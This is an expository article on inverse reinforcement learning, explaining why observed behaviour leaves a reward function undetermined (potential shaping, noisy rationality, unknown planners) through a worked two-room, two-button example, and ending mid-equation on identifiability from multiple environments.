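# Reward identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning and the role of human-supplied features

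## Learning a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. These goals are expressed as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and the agent is assumed to act so as to maximise the total. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the name for both the problem and the methods used to solve it.

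In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward, and an algorithm finds behaviour that collects a lot of it, mostly by trial and error. This works well for chess, where the reward is easy to write down (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw). Nobody has a comparable formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples that Rawat and Rust (2026) borrow from earlier work in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. People can still demonstrate these tasks, and IRL starts from their demonstrations. Economists have studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and some of the clearest thinking about it comes from them.

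Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so an observer who wants a single answer needs information beyond the behaviour itself. Very often, the observer adds a list of features, which are the aspects of a situation that a person thinks might matter.

### Two rooms and two buttons

A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. A woman lives in two rooms, A and B, each with the same two buttons. Button a takes her to room A and button b takes her to room B, whichever room she is in, so pressing b in room B keeps her there. She presses one button per step and never stops.

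The rooms are the *states* and the buttons are the *actions*. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for each state and action. Here they are all 0 or 1, but in general an action can have an uncertain result. The literature writes s for any state and a for any action (not only button a), so the reward is r(s,a). Suppose she gets 1 for each press of b and 0 for each press of a, in both rooms. The *discount factor*, γ, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.5, a reward one step away counts half and a reward two steps away counts a quarter.

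Together these make up a Markov decision process, called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use *environment* for everything in the process except the reward. The term is useful because the observer in IRL usually knows the environment but not the reward.

A *policy* gives the probabilities with which she chooses each action in each state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted total of reward she can expect from there on. If she always presses b, the value is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 in either room. Actions have values too:

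Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

If she acts as well as possible afterwards, pressing b is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Pressing a is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, because she can go back to b on the next step. So one wrong press lowers her total discounted reward by 1.

### The problem, and why a copy of the policy is not enough

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the inverse problem of learning a reward function from behaviour in an extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). He pointed out that the rewards of people and animals are not visible, and that we often know which attributes someone is weighing, such as speed and cost, but not how much each one counts.

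Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They describe the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The observer knows the environment and, in the easier version, the person's entire policy. In the more realistic version, instead of the policy, the observer has only a finite set of *trajectories*, records of which states the person passed through and what she did there. Ng and Russell wanted to teach machines skills from an expert's example and to find out what reward a natural system is maximising.

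Many people train a machine to behave like an expert by copying the expert's policy, without learning a reward. This is called imitation learning or behavioural cloning. Ng and Russell argued for learning the reward because it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018).

The two-room example shows what "transferable" means. A second woman gets 2 for every step she begins in room B and nothing for every step she begins in room A, whichever button she presses. Her best policy is also to press b every time. An electrician then swaps the wires, so that a leads to B and b leads to A. A machine that copied her old policy keeps pressing b and ends up in room A permanently. An observer who knows her reward can work out the new best policy, which is to press a.

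Economists want to infer rewards for much the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data hardly show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred the preferences of Danish car owners from their choices under the high tax, then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes. In the model, a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These results are forecasts, not measured outcomes, but a model that only copied existing behaviour could not have produced them.

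The claim is also that a reward is succinct. A policy has to cover every state, while a reward may need only a few numbers. But reward models can still be large. Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, in what Rawat and Rust believe to be the largest published application of IRL. Route recommendations based on the model improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. This is good evidence that the inferred reward is useful for recommending routes, but weaker evidence that it is the reward the travellers actually had.

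Sometimes, too, people want to know the reward itself, and no machine will act on it. Amin and Singh mention a psychologist trying to understand what motivates a mouse, and a marketer who wants to know what visitors to a website value. A reward that only reproduces the behaviour is of little use to the psychologist or the marketer.

All of these cases depend on assumptions about what the person believes. The usual set-up assumes that the discount factor is known and that she has the transition probabilities right. If she thinks button b leads to room A, an observer who assumes otherwise will misread her choice. Researchers can also infer beliefs when they know the reward. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers could safely assume the reward (1 for winning, 0 for losing) and therefore infer the servers' beliefs about where to aim.

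### Optimal people and noisy people

Getting from button presses back to a reward also takes a theory of how rewards produce button presses. Two theories dominate.

Ng and Russell assume that the person is perfectly optimal, so in each state she takes an action with the highest value. This assumption is simple but brittle. The first woman should press b every time, so one press of a, for whatever reason, has probability zero under the model, which rules out her true reward. Rawat and Rust raise the same objection for real data, in which different people in the same observed state typically do different things. The assumption also prevents the observer from learning how strong her preference is. If she always presses b, the observer learns that b is worth at least as much as a, but not how much more.

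The second theory makes the person *noisily rational*. She chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability instead of always choosing the best:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available to her in state s, and σ is the noise level. As σ falls towards zero, her choices become optimal, and as it grows, they approach uniformly random. This is the Boltzmann model, also called the entropy-regularised, softmax or multinomial logit model.

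The values in the formula also need a small change, because her future choices will also be noisy. The value of a state becomes a smoothed maximum over its actions, V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ), instead of the value of its best action. For the first woman with σ = 1, this is about 2.63 in each room. Pressing b is then worth 1 + 0.5 × 2.63 ≈ 2.31, and pressing a is worth about 1.31. The difference is exactly 1, so she presses b with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73 in both rooms.

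The observer can now run the calculation backwards. She presses b about 2.7 times as often as a. The logarithm of that ratio (the log-odds) is about 1, and it equals the difference between the two action values divided by σ. Her "mistakes" are therefore useful, because their frequency measures how much she prefers one button to the other. At σ = 4, with the same rewards, she would press b only 56 per cent of the time. But doubling both her rewards and σ would not change her behaviour, so the observer has to fix σ, commonly at 1, before the sizes of the rewards mean anything.

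The noise can be interpreted in at least two ways. Economists in the tradition that Rawat and Rust describe suppose that she is fully rational and has shifting private tastes that the observer cannot see, so she has a reason whenever she presses a. On this account, her smoothed value, 2.63, exceeds the 2 she would get by always pressing b because it includes what she gains from satisfying those tastes. In much of the IRL literature, the agent instead gets a bonus for randomness itself. Rawat and Rust find that odd as an account of people, who have no evident reason to care how random their policy is. Both interpretations lead to identical formulas, so observing her button presses cannot show which is right.

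A third reading treats the noise as error. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), use the exponential formula with unsmoothed values, as if the person might slip now but will act perfectly from the next step on. This makes no difference in the example so far, because both rooms are equally good. If she instead gets 1 only for pressing b while already in room B, again with σ = 1, the smoothed values give probabilities of pressing b of 0.59 in room A and 0.79 in room B, while the unsmoothed values give 0.62 and 0.82. The difference is small, but an observer who picks the wrong version will attribute it to her preferences. Ramachandran and Amir also, unlike earlier work, report a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one.

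### Rewards as weighted sums of features

With two rooms and two buttons, the reward is four numbers, and one can simply list them. For a road network or a robot arm the list is hopeless, so most work writes the reward as a weighted sum:

r(s,a) = w·f(s,a) = w₁f₁(s,a) + w₂f₂(s,a) + … + wₖfₖ(s,a)

Each f is a *feature* (some authors say "basis function"), a measurable aspect of the state or action, such as the distance between a robot's hand and a laptop. Each w is a *weight*, a number that determines how much the feature raises or lowers the reward. A feature can be any function of the state and action, including the square of a distance or a flag that switches on at a red light, so the choice of features restricts the reward more than the form of the formula does. In the standard formulation, a person chooses the features and the algorithm then finds the weights.

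Two features are enough for the rooms example. The first is 1 when the woman presses b and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 when she is in room B and 0 otherwise. The woman who likes the button has weights (1, 0), and the woman who likes the room has weights (0, 2).

A policy's *discounted feature totals*, often called feature expectations, are the amounts of each feature it accumulates, discounted as before. When the reward is linear, the policy's value is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its weight. If a woman starts in room A and always presses b, the total for the first feature is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. The total for the second is 0 + ½ + ¼ + … = 1, since she spends the first step in room A. The policy is therefore worth 1 × 2 = 2 to the first woman and 2 × 1 = 2 to the second.

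It follows that two policies with equal feature totals are equally good under every set of weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this to build an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert's, judged by the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. This is about all somebody needs if they only want a machine to do the same job in the same place, so the ambiguity of rewards stops mattering to them. But the guarantee covers only the environment in which the expert was observed, and it assumes the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the listed features.

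Maximum causal entropy IRL also uses feature totals. Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at that time in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The method looks for the most random policy whose feature totals match the observed ones, and that policy is noisily rational for some set of weights. To find the weights, an algorithm starts with a guess, computes the totals it implies, and raises or lowers each weight according to the mismatch. For the woman who likes the button, using only the first feature, the observed total is 0.73 × 2 ≈ 1.46. At a starting weight of 0, she would choose as if by coin toss, giving a total of 1. This is too low, so the algorithm raises the weight. At a weight of 1 the totals agree and the search stops.

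### Identifiability and transfer

The *compatible rewards* are all the reward functions under which the behavioural model predicts the observed behaviour. A reward is *identifiable* when the compatible rewards differ only in some stated, harmless way. The standard example is an added constant. If the woman gets 5 extra points for every press of either button, each value in the problem goes up by 10, so no comparison between actions changes. Amin and Singh, who assume perfectly optimal agents, also count multiplication by a positive number as harmless, like a switch from dollars to cents. It is not harmless for a noisily rational person with a fixed σ, because doubling the first woman's reward raises her probability of pressing b from 0.73 to 0.88.

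*Transfer* means using an inferred reward to predict or choose behaviour in an environment other than the one observed. If the second woman is also noisily rational, with σ = 1, she too presses b with probability 0.73 in both rooms, so no record of button presses, however long, can distinguish her from the first. But after the electrician's visit, one of them keeps pressing b and the other switches to a, so an observer who inferred the wrong reward would predict the wrong button. Transfer therefore requires something other than their behaviour in the original rooms to single out one reward.

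## Why behaviour leaves the reward undetermined

The woman who likes the button and the woman who likes the room behave identically, and many other rewards would produce the same behaviour, for several reasons. Some of these reasons are trivial because the extra rewards would lead to the same behaviour in any environment, but others matter when someone wants to use the reward for something new.

### Constant rewards and changes of scale

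A person who gets the same reward for everything collects the same total whatever she does, so every policy is optimal for her, including the one the observer sees. Amin and Singh point out that an observer who assumes perfect optimality cannot rule out this explanation with further observation, even in new environments. An indifferent person can behave exactly like someone with preferences, so any algorithm that always recognized indifference would misjudge some people who do have preferences. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to find the right reward only when the true reward is not constant.

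The noisily rational model avoids this problem. Under this model, a woman who got nothing from either button would press each half the time, so a long record in which she presses b 73 per cent of the time rules out indifference.

The other trivial causes are the two harmless changes described earlier, adding a constant and, for an optimal person, changing the units. Amin and Singh remove both by standardising the rewards. They subtract the lowest reward and divide by the range, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states become 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. They prove that two rewards produce the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment if and only if their standardised versions are the same.

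### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced a less obvious cause in 1999. Attach a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state. Whenever the person moves from state s to state s′, change her reward to

r′ = r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The agent gains γΦ(s′) on the step into s′ and loses Φ(s′) on the next step, as she leaves. Because the loss comes one step later, it is discounted by γ, and the two amounts cancel.

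The algebra is short. Add up the shaped reward over the first T steps, starting in state s₀:

Σ γᵗ[r_t + γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = Σ γᵗ r_t + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, because γ is below 1. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The return of every policy from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

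A noisily rational person also responds to the sizes of the gaps between actions, so for her the argument needs another step. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the proof in full. Suppose that shaping lowers every action value in state s by Φ(s), giving Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Subtracting the same number from all the actions in a state lowers their smoothed maximum by that number too, so V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). Now put this into the definition of an action value, writing E for the average over possible next states:

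Q′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The supposition satisfies these equations, and since they have only one solution, it is correct. The factor exp(−Φ(s)/σ) then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula for the choice probabilities and cancels, so she presses every button exactly as often as before.

In the two-room example, take the woman who gets a reward of 1 for each press of b, and set Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −2, with γ = 0.5 as before.

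| | Original reward | γΦ(s′) | −Φ(s) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a in room A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press b in room A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Press a in room B | 0 | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| Press b in room B | 1 | −1 | +2 | 2 |

The last column shows the reward of the woman who likes the room. She gets 2 points for every step she begins in B, whichever button she presses. Pressing b adds nothing to her reward now, but it puts her in room B one step later, and 2 points one step later are worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 now. A press of b is worth the same to the woman who likes the button.

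*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) recounts Ng, Harada and Russell's proof that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. The two women nevertheless press different buttons after the electrician swaps the wires, because the −1 in the γΦ(s′) column can be recorded in two ways. Strictly, it is a penalty for *arriving in room B*. Under the original wiring, a woman arrives in B exactly when she presses b, so an observer can just as well record it as a penalty for *pressing b*, and that version is the reward of the woman who likes the room. With the wires swapped, the two penalties fall on different buttons. Penalising arrival in B still makes b the best choice, while penalising pressing b makes a the best choice.

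Shaping alone does not cause prediction errors, as long as the discount factor stays the same. The errors come from an environment in which pressing b and arriving in B always happen together.

### Too little variety in what was observed

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of unidentifiability. *Representational unidentifiability* covers constant rewards and changes of scale. It never goes away, and they consider it superficial. *Experimental unidentifiability* occurs when the observed behaviour is optimal under two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some environment.

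Suppose there is also a room C, with a button c that leads to it, and the woman's reward depends only on which room she is in. She always presses b. Her rewards for rooms A, B and C could be 0, 1 and 0.9, or they could be 0.9, 1 and 0. No change of units turns one list into the other, because the second-best room is C in the first list and A in the second. While she can always go to B, her behaviour doesn't show which of the other two she prefers. If somebody locked room B, her next choice would show it, which is why Amin and Singh propose watching the same person in several environments.

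If a person acts optimally, the rewards compatible with her behaviour are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities, a result that Amin and Singh take from Ng and Russell. Each inequality covers one state and one action she did not take there, and requires that the action she took be worth at least as much. In the original two rooms, suppose she gets w₁ for each press of b and w₂ for each step begun in room B. Pressing b instead of a brings w₁ now and 0.5 × w₂ one step later, so her always pressing b shows only that w₁ + 0.5w₂ is not negative. Half of all possible pairs of w₁ and w₂ satisfy this inequality.

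Even this overstates what the observer learns, because it assumes he knows her whole policy. Suppose the optimal woman who likes the button starts in room B. She never leaves, so he never sees what she would do in room A. Pressing a in room A could be worth anything below 2 points per press. At 2, moving to A and staying there would be just as good for her, and above 2 she would have moved. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, in general, the reward in states an optimal person never visits is almost unconstrained, provided it is not high enough to make her go there.

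Noise also helps an observer estimate a person's policy. A noisily rational person takes each action occasionally, so she eventually visits every state she can reach. The observer can estimate her policy in a state by counting how often she chose each action there. With a long enough record, his estimate becomes as accurate as he likes, so any remaining ambiguity about the reward isn't due to a shortage of data.

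### One compatible reward for every set of values

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much is left. Under the noisily rational model, the log-probability of an action, multiplied by σ, equals Q(s,a) − V(s). Substitute the definition of Q and rearrange:

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Here T(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. (Cao and colleagues write λ for σ.) The observer knows σ, γ, T and the policy π, but not V, the agent's valuation of each state.

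The theorem is that V can be any function of the state. Whatever number v(s) we choose for each state s, the formula gives exactly one reward function. A noisily rational person with that reward would follow the observed policy and value each state s at v(s).

Potential shaping is a quick way to see why. When v = 0 everywhere, the reward is σ log π(a|s). Future states add nothing, so the action values are also σ log π(a|s). The choice formula turns these values back into π, and their smoothed maximum is σ log 1 = 0, which matches v = 0. This reward is therefore compatible. Any other choice of v shapes it with the potential Φ = −v, and shaping does not change the policy.

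Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

In the two rooms, the observer has four unknown rewards and two observed log-odds, one for each room:

r(A,b) − r(A,a) + 0.5[V(B) − V(A)] = 1

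r(B,b) − r(B,a) + 0.5[V(B) − V(A)] = 1

Two degrees of freedom remain. One is the added constant, which is harmless. Holding v(A) at 2.63 fixes that constant so that pressing a in room A is worth 0. The other is the value of room B, and the table shows four choices for it.

| v(A) | v(B) | Reward for each press of b | Reward for each step begun in room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.63 | 0.63 | 2 | −2 |
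| 2.63 | 2.63 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.63 | 4.63 | 0 | 2 |
| 2.63 | 6.63 | −1 | 4 |

The second and third rows describe the two women from before. In the first row she enjoys the button and dislikes the room it takes her to, and in the last she dislikes the button but presses it for the sake of the room. Under all four rewards she presses b 73 per cent of the time. The compatible rewards are those with w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1, plus any constant. These form a line, whereas the optimal model allowed half the plane, so the noise has removed a great deal of ambiguity. But even a perfect record of her behaviour does not settle whether she likes room B, hates it or is indifferent to it.

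Kang credits this conclusion to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that two rewards with the same choice probabilities in the same environment can differ only by a potential. Economists usually remove the potential by choosing an *anchor action* in each state and treating its reward as known, often zero. In John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, whose cost is specified in the model. Kang proves that an anchor, together with the policy and the environment, determines the whole reward.

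Kang calls this a normalisation and not a restriction, because it does not limit the preferences that the model can represent. That is reasonable as long as nobody changes the environment. But if the observer anchors button a at zero in both rooms, the calculation always returns the rewards of the woman who likes the button. If he is in fact watching the woman who likes the room, for whom pressing a in room B is worth 2, he will describe her present behaviour perfectly but wrongly predict what she does after the rewiring. To avoid this error he needs an anchor that is true, and he can't confirm that from her behaviour.

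Setting v to the same number everywhere also means assuming that no state is better to be in than any other. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy IRL methods tacitly make this assumption, and so treat the person as if she looked only one step ahead.

Behaviour leaves the reward undetermined because each choice reflects both what a person gets now and what she expects later. Sometimes the situation separates the two. Suppose both women know that the next press is their last and that nothing follows it. The woman who likes the button still presses b with probability 0.73. The woman who likes the room gains nothing from reaching room B, so she presses either button with equal probability. Cao and colleagues prove that, with a known end date and a reward that doesn't change over time, behaviour can determine the reward up to a constant, provided the person's actions lead to sufficiently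 varied sequences of states. Observing people with different discount factors can also separate present from future rewards.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results from finite sets of states and actions to much more general spaces, including continuous ones.

### How the ambiguity depends on the data and on the use

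Researchers can learn about a person's reward by watching them act, or by asking them which of two recorded pieces of behaviour is better. Skalse and colleagues compared many such sources of data, assuming that the observer has unlimited data and that the person behaves exactly as modelled. For each source, they worked out which changes to the reward would leave the data the same.

Of the data sources compared, an optimal policy leaves the reward most undetermined. For any assignment of values to the states, a reward fits the policy if the observed actions achieve those values exactly and all other actions fall short by any amount. A noisily rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and one technical freedom described below. This holds whether the person accounts for her own future noise when valuing actions or, as in Ramachandran and Amir's version, assumes she will act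 optimally from then on.

Noisy behaviour reveals more about the reward than perfect behaviour does, but only when mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. A person who pressed a random button on every tenth turn would tell an observer no more about her preferences than someone who always chose optimally.

Comparisons can reveal more about the reward. Suppose a judge prefers one clip to another with a probability that follows the same exponential formula, applied to the total discounted reward in each clip. Skalse and colleagues prove that if she compares short clips of every kind, her answers determine the reward of every possible step exactly. For example, suppose the two women compare a clip of someone pressing button a once in room A with a clip of someone pressing it once in room B. The woman who likes the button gets 0 from each clip, so she picks at random. The woman who likes the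 room gets 0 from the first and 2 from the second, so she picks the second 88 per cent of the time. A few dozen such questions would tell the women apart, which observing any number of their button presses could not do.

Comparisons of short clips can distinguish the two women because a clip leaves out the rewards that come after it ends. If the judge compares only complete, endless trajectories that start in room A, the ambiguity comes back. Both women value always pressing b at 2 and pressing b once and then a forever at 1, and they agree on every other sequence too. Formally, the data are still consistent with any shaping whose potential is the same in all the starting states. If trajectories can start in either room, the potential must therefore be constant, and the comparisons can distinguish the women.

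The result for short clips also requires the judge to score only what happens in the clip. If she also gives credit for where the clip ends, because she can see that room B is a nice place to finish, her score includes what she expects to happen afterwards. Comparisons between clips that start in the same room would then no longer distinguish the two women. Skalse and colleagues warn that the findings on noisy comparisons rely very heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

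If the judge never makes a mistake, her comparisons reveal only how she ranks the outcomes. That ranking may not determine the best choice when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose she can take a sure prize or toss a fair coin for a bigger one, with no later rewards either way. She ranks losing the toss lowest, the sure prize next and winning highest. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 fit this ranking, and so do 0, 9 and 10. The toss is worth 5 on average under both, so she should gamble with the first set of rewards and take the sure prize with the second.

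Whether this ambiguity is a problem depends on what the reward is for. According to Skalse and colleagues, a source of data is good enough for a use if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result in that use. Nearly all the sources, including plain observation of an optimal or noisily rational person, are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. Error-free comparisons are the notable exception, for the reason just given. The psychologist studying the mouse wants the reward itself, so even potential shaping leaves too much ambiguity for her.

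Transfer to a new environment is the hardest case, because rewards that explain the same behaviour in one environment can differ in another. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on where an action leads as well as on the state and the action. Suppose that a faulty lift takes a woman to floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability. A reward of 10 for reaching floor 1 and −10 for reaching floor 2 averages to 0, as does a reward of 0 for both floors, so an observer cannot tell from her willingness to take the lift which reward she has. If someone repairs the lift so that it always goes to floor 1, taking it is worth 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second.

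A general theorem covers actions whose consequences differ between the old environment and the new one. For any average reward we choose for these actions in the new environment, some reward function compatible with the observed behaviour produces it. This freedom disappears if the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. But that assumption may be false, and the ambiguity from potential shaping remains either way.

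Combining sources helps identify the reward when each source leaves an ambiguity that another resolves. However, Skalse and colleagues found that most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same.

### When nobody knows how rational the person is

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the woman turns rewards into actions and lacks only her reward. An observer of real people doesn't know this, because people procrastinate, misjudge odds and get tired. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens when an observer has to infer both a person's rationality and her reward.

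Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair consisting of her reward function R and her *planner* p. The planner is a rule that converts any reward function into a policy, and it contains all her skill, bias and carelessness. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) is the policy she follows. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows her policy and the environment completely, so he can predict everything she will do and has nothing more to learn by watching her.

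When the planner is unknown, every reward R is compatible with the observed policy, because the planner could be one that ignores R and produces that policy.

Take a chess player who loses most of her games. The natural account is that she wants to win and plans badly. Armstrong and Mindermann's *degenerate* pairs explain the same moves without any such story:

- She wants nothing at all (her reward is 0 everywhere), and her planner produces these moves regardless.
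- She gets 1 for each move that she in fact makes and 0 for any other, and she always takes the largest immediate reward. On this account she has never made a mistake.
- She gets −1 for each move that she in fact makes and 0 for any other, and she always takes the smallest immediate reward. On this account she has never done anything else.

The *reversed* pair flips the sign of the reward in the natural account and replaces her planner with one that flips the sign of any reward before using it. The two reversals cancel, so this pair also produces the same moves. In this account, she wants to lose but plans as if she wanted to win. Watching her in other environments would not distinguish the two accounts, because the signs cancel there as well.

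Suppose a machine has to choose a policy on her behalf without knowing whether her reward is R or −R. If it is R, the machine falls short by the gap between the best possible total and its own. If it is −R, the machine falls short by the gap between its own total and the worst possible one. These two shortfalls add up to the whole gap between best and worst, so at least one is half that gap or more. In the two rooms, a machine that doesn't know whether a press of b is worth 1 or −1 can do no better than toss a coin at each step. It then loses 1 point out of a possible 2 whichever is true. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues.

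An obvious response is that these explanations are silly, and that a sensible observer would prefer a simpler one. The paper's main contribution is to show that simplicity does not favour the sensible account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Their argument has three steps:

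1. A program that outputs any compatible pair needs only a short addition to output the policy, since all it has to do is apply the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair is much simpler than the policy.
2. A program that outputs the policy needs only a short addition to output each degenerate pair. "Give 1 for whatever the policy does" takes one line.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small number of bits, c, of the simplest compatible pair there is.

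Reversing two signs is also a short addition, so the reversed pair is within c bits of the natural one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with evidence, that the sensible account is more complicated than the degenerate ones, though these steps do not prove it. Specifying which of someone's actions are mistakes, and how bad they are, takes a lot of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would need to get that difference right. It would also have to choose between conflicting judgements of what is rational, which vary between people, across cultures, and even when the same person answers twice. The degenerate pairs need none of this information.

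A simplicity prior usually halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so a reversed pair ten bits longer than the sensible one would start out about a thousand times less likely. If the sensible account were the simplest, that might be enough for practical purposes. But if the conjecture is right and the degenerate pairs are simpler, the same prior overwhelmingly favours them. The conjecture seems likely to be true, since the sensible account has to contain every judgement about what counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann also raise a technical objection. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single character. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no settled definition of a reasonable one.

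They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* (beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational) that he cannot get from behaviour alone. They compare this to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. People judge each other's aims and mistakes every day and often agree, so on this view people must already share assumptions of this kind.

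Replies in the literature mostly accept the argument and supply the assumptions. One approach is to specify particular biases. Owain Evans and colleagues infer someone's preferences together with a tendency to plan only a few steps ahead, or to discount the future hyperbolically, giving extra weight to the immediate present. This allows only a few kinds of planner, and the reversed one isn't among them. Another approach treats biases as the best that a mind with limited computing power could do. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is extremely difficult in practice, and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's goals.

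An observer can also learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Rohin Shah and colleagues with pioneering this in 2019 by learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, and report that Shah's group had significant practical difficulties. The reasoning is sound when the reward is already known, as in the tennis study, because watching enough people pursue known goals reveals their planner and would immediately expose a reversed one. But the observer then has to assume that people use the same planner when he doesn't know their goals, and a person may well plan her tennis serve more carefully than her savings.

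Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human planning will ever be entirely correct, so inferences built on one can go wrong in ways that more data will not fix. But dismissing the reversed pair requires only the weak assumption that people, on the whole, do better than chance at getting what they want. Working out how much the chess player minds losing requires a much more detailed model of how she plans.

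## What observing the same person in other environments can settle

If the observer knows how a woman turns rewards into actions, he can learn more about her reward by watching her in another environment. Her reward must stay the same while either the effects of her actions or her patience changes. Some rewards that explained her behaviour in the first environment will not explain it in the second.

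### Solving for the reward from two observations

The noisily rational woman who likes the button, with σ = 1, again gets reward w₁ for each press of b and w₂ for each step she begins in room B. The log-odds that she presses b were w₁ + 0.5w₂ when the discount factor was 0.5, and they are w₁ + γw₂ for any discount factor γ.

With γ = 0.5 she presses b 73 per cent of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. Suppose the observer also watches her at a time when she is more patient, with γ = 0.9, and she still presses b 73 per cent of the time. He now has two equations:

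w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1

w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 1

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.4w₂ = 0, so w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 1. She likes the button and doesn't care about the room. A patient person gives more weight to where a button leads, so for the woman who likes the room, the log-odds of pressing b would have risen to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and she would have pressed it 86 per cent of the time.

Having the electrician swap the wires could also have settled the question. With the wires swapped and γ back at 0.5, the log-odds of pressing b are w₁ − 0.5w₂. This equals 1 for the woman who likes the button and −1 for the woman who likes the room, so the woman who likes the room would press b 27 per cent of the time.

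The same method works for any finite number of states. The formula for the rewards compatible with a single policy contains the unknown state values V. Two environments give two such formulas for the same reward, so the observer can set them equal and move everything he has observed to the right:

[V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s,a)V₁(s′)] − [V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s,a)V₂(s′)] = σ log π₂(a|s) − σ log π₁(a|s)

There is one equation for each state and action. The unknowns are the values of the states in each environment, 2|S| numbers in all, where |S| is the number of states. Cao and colleagues proved that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough for these equations to pin down the values, but they stated the requirement in a form that is awkward to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in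 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. Write Tᵢᵃ for the table of transition probabilities for action a in environment i, and I for the identity matrix. Then stack one block of rows for each action:

[ I − γ₁T₁ᵃ  −(I − γ₂T₂ᵃ) ]

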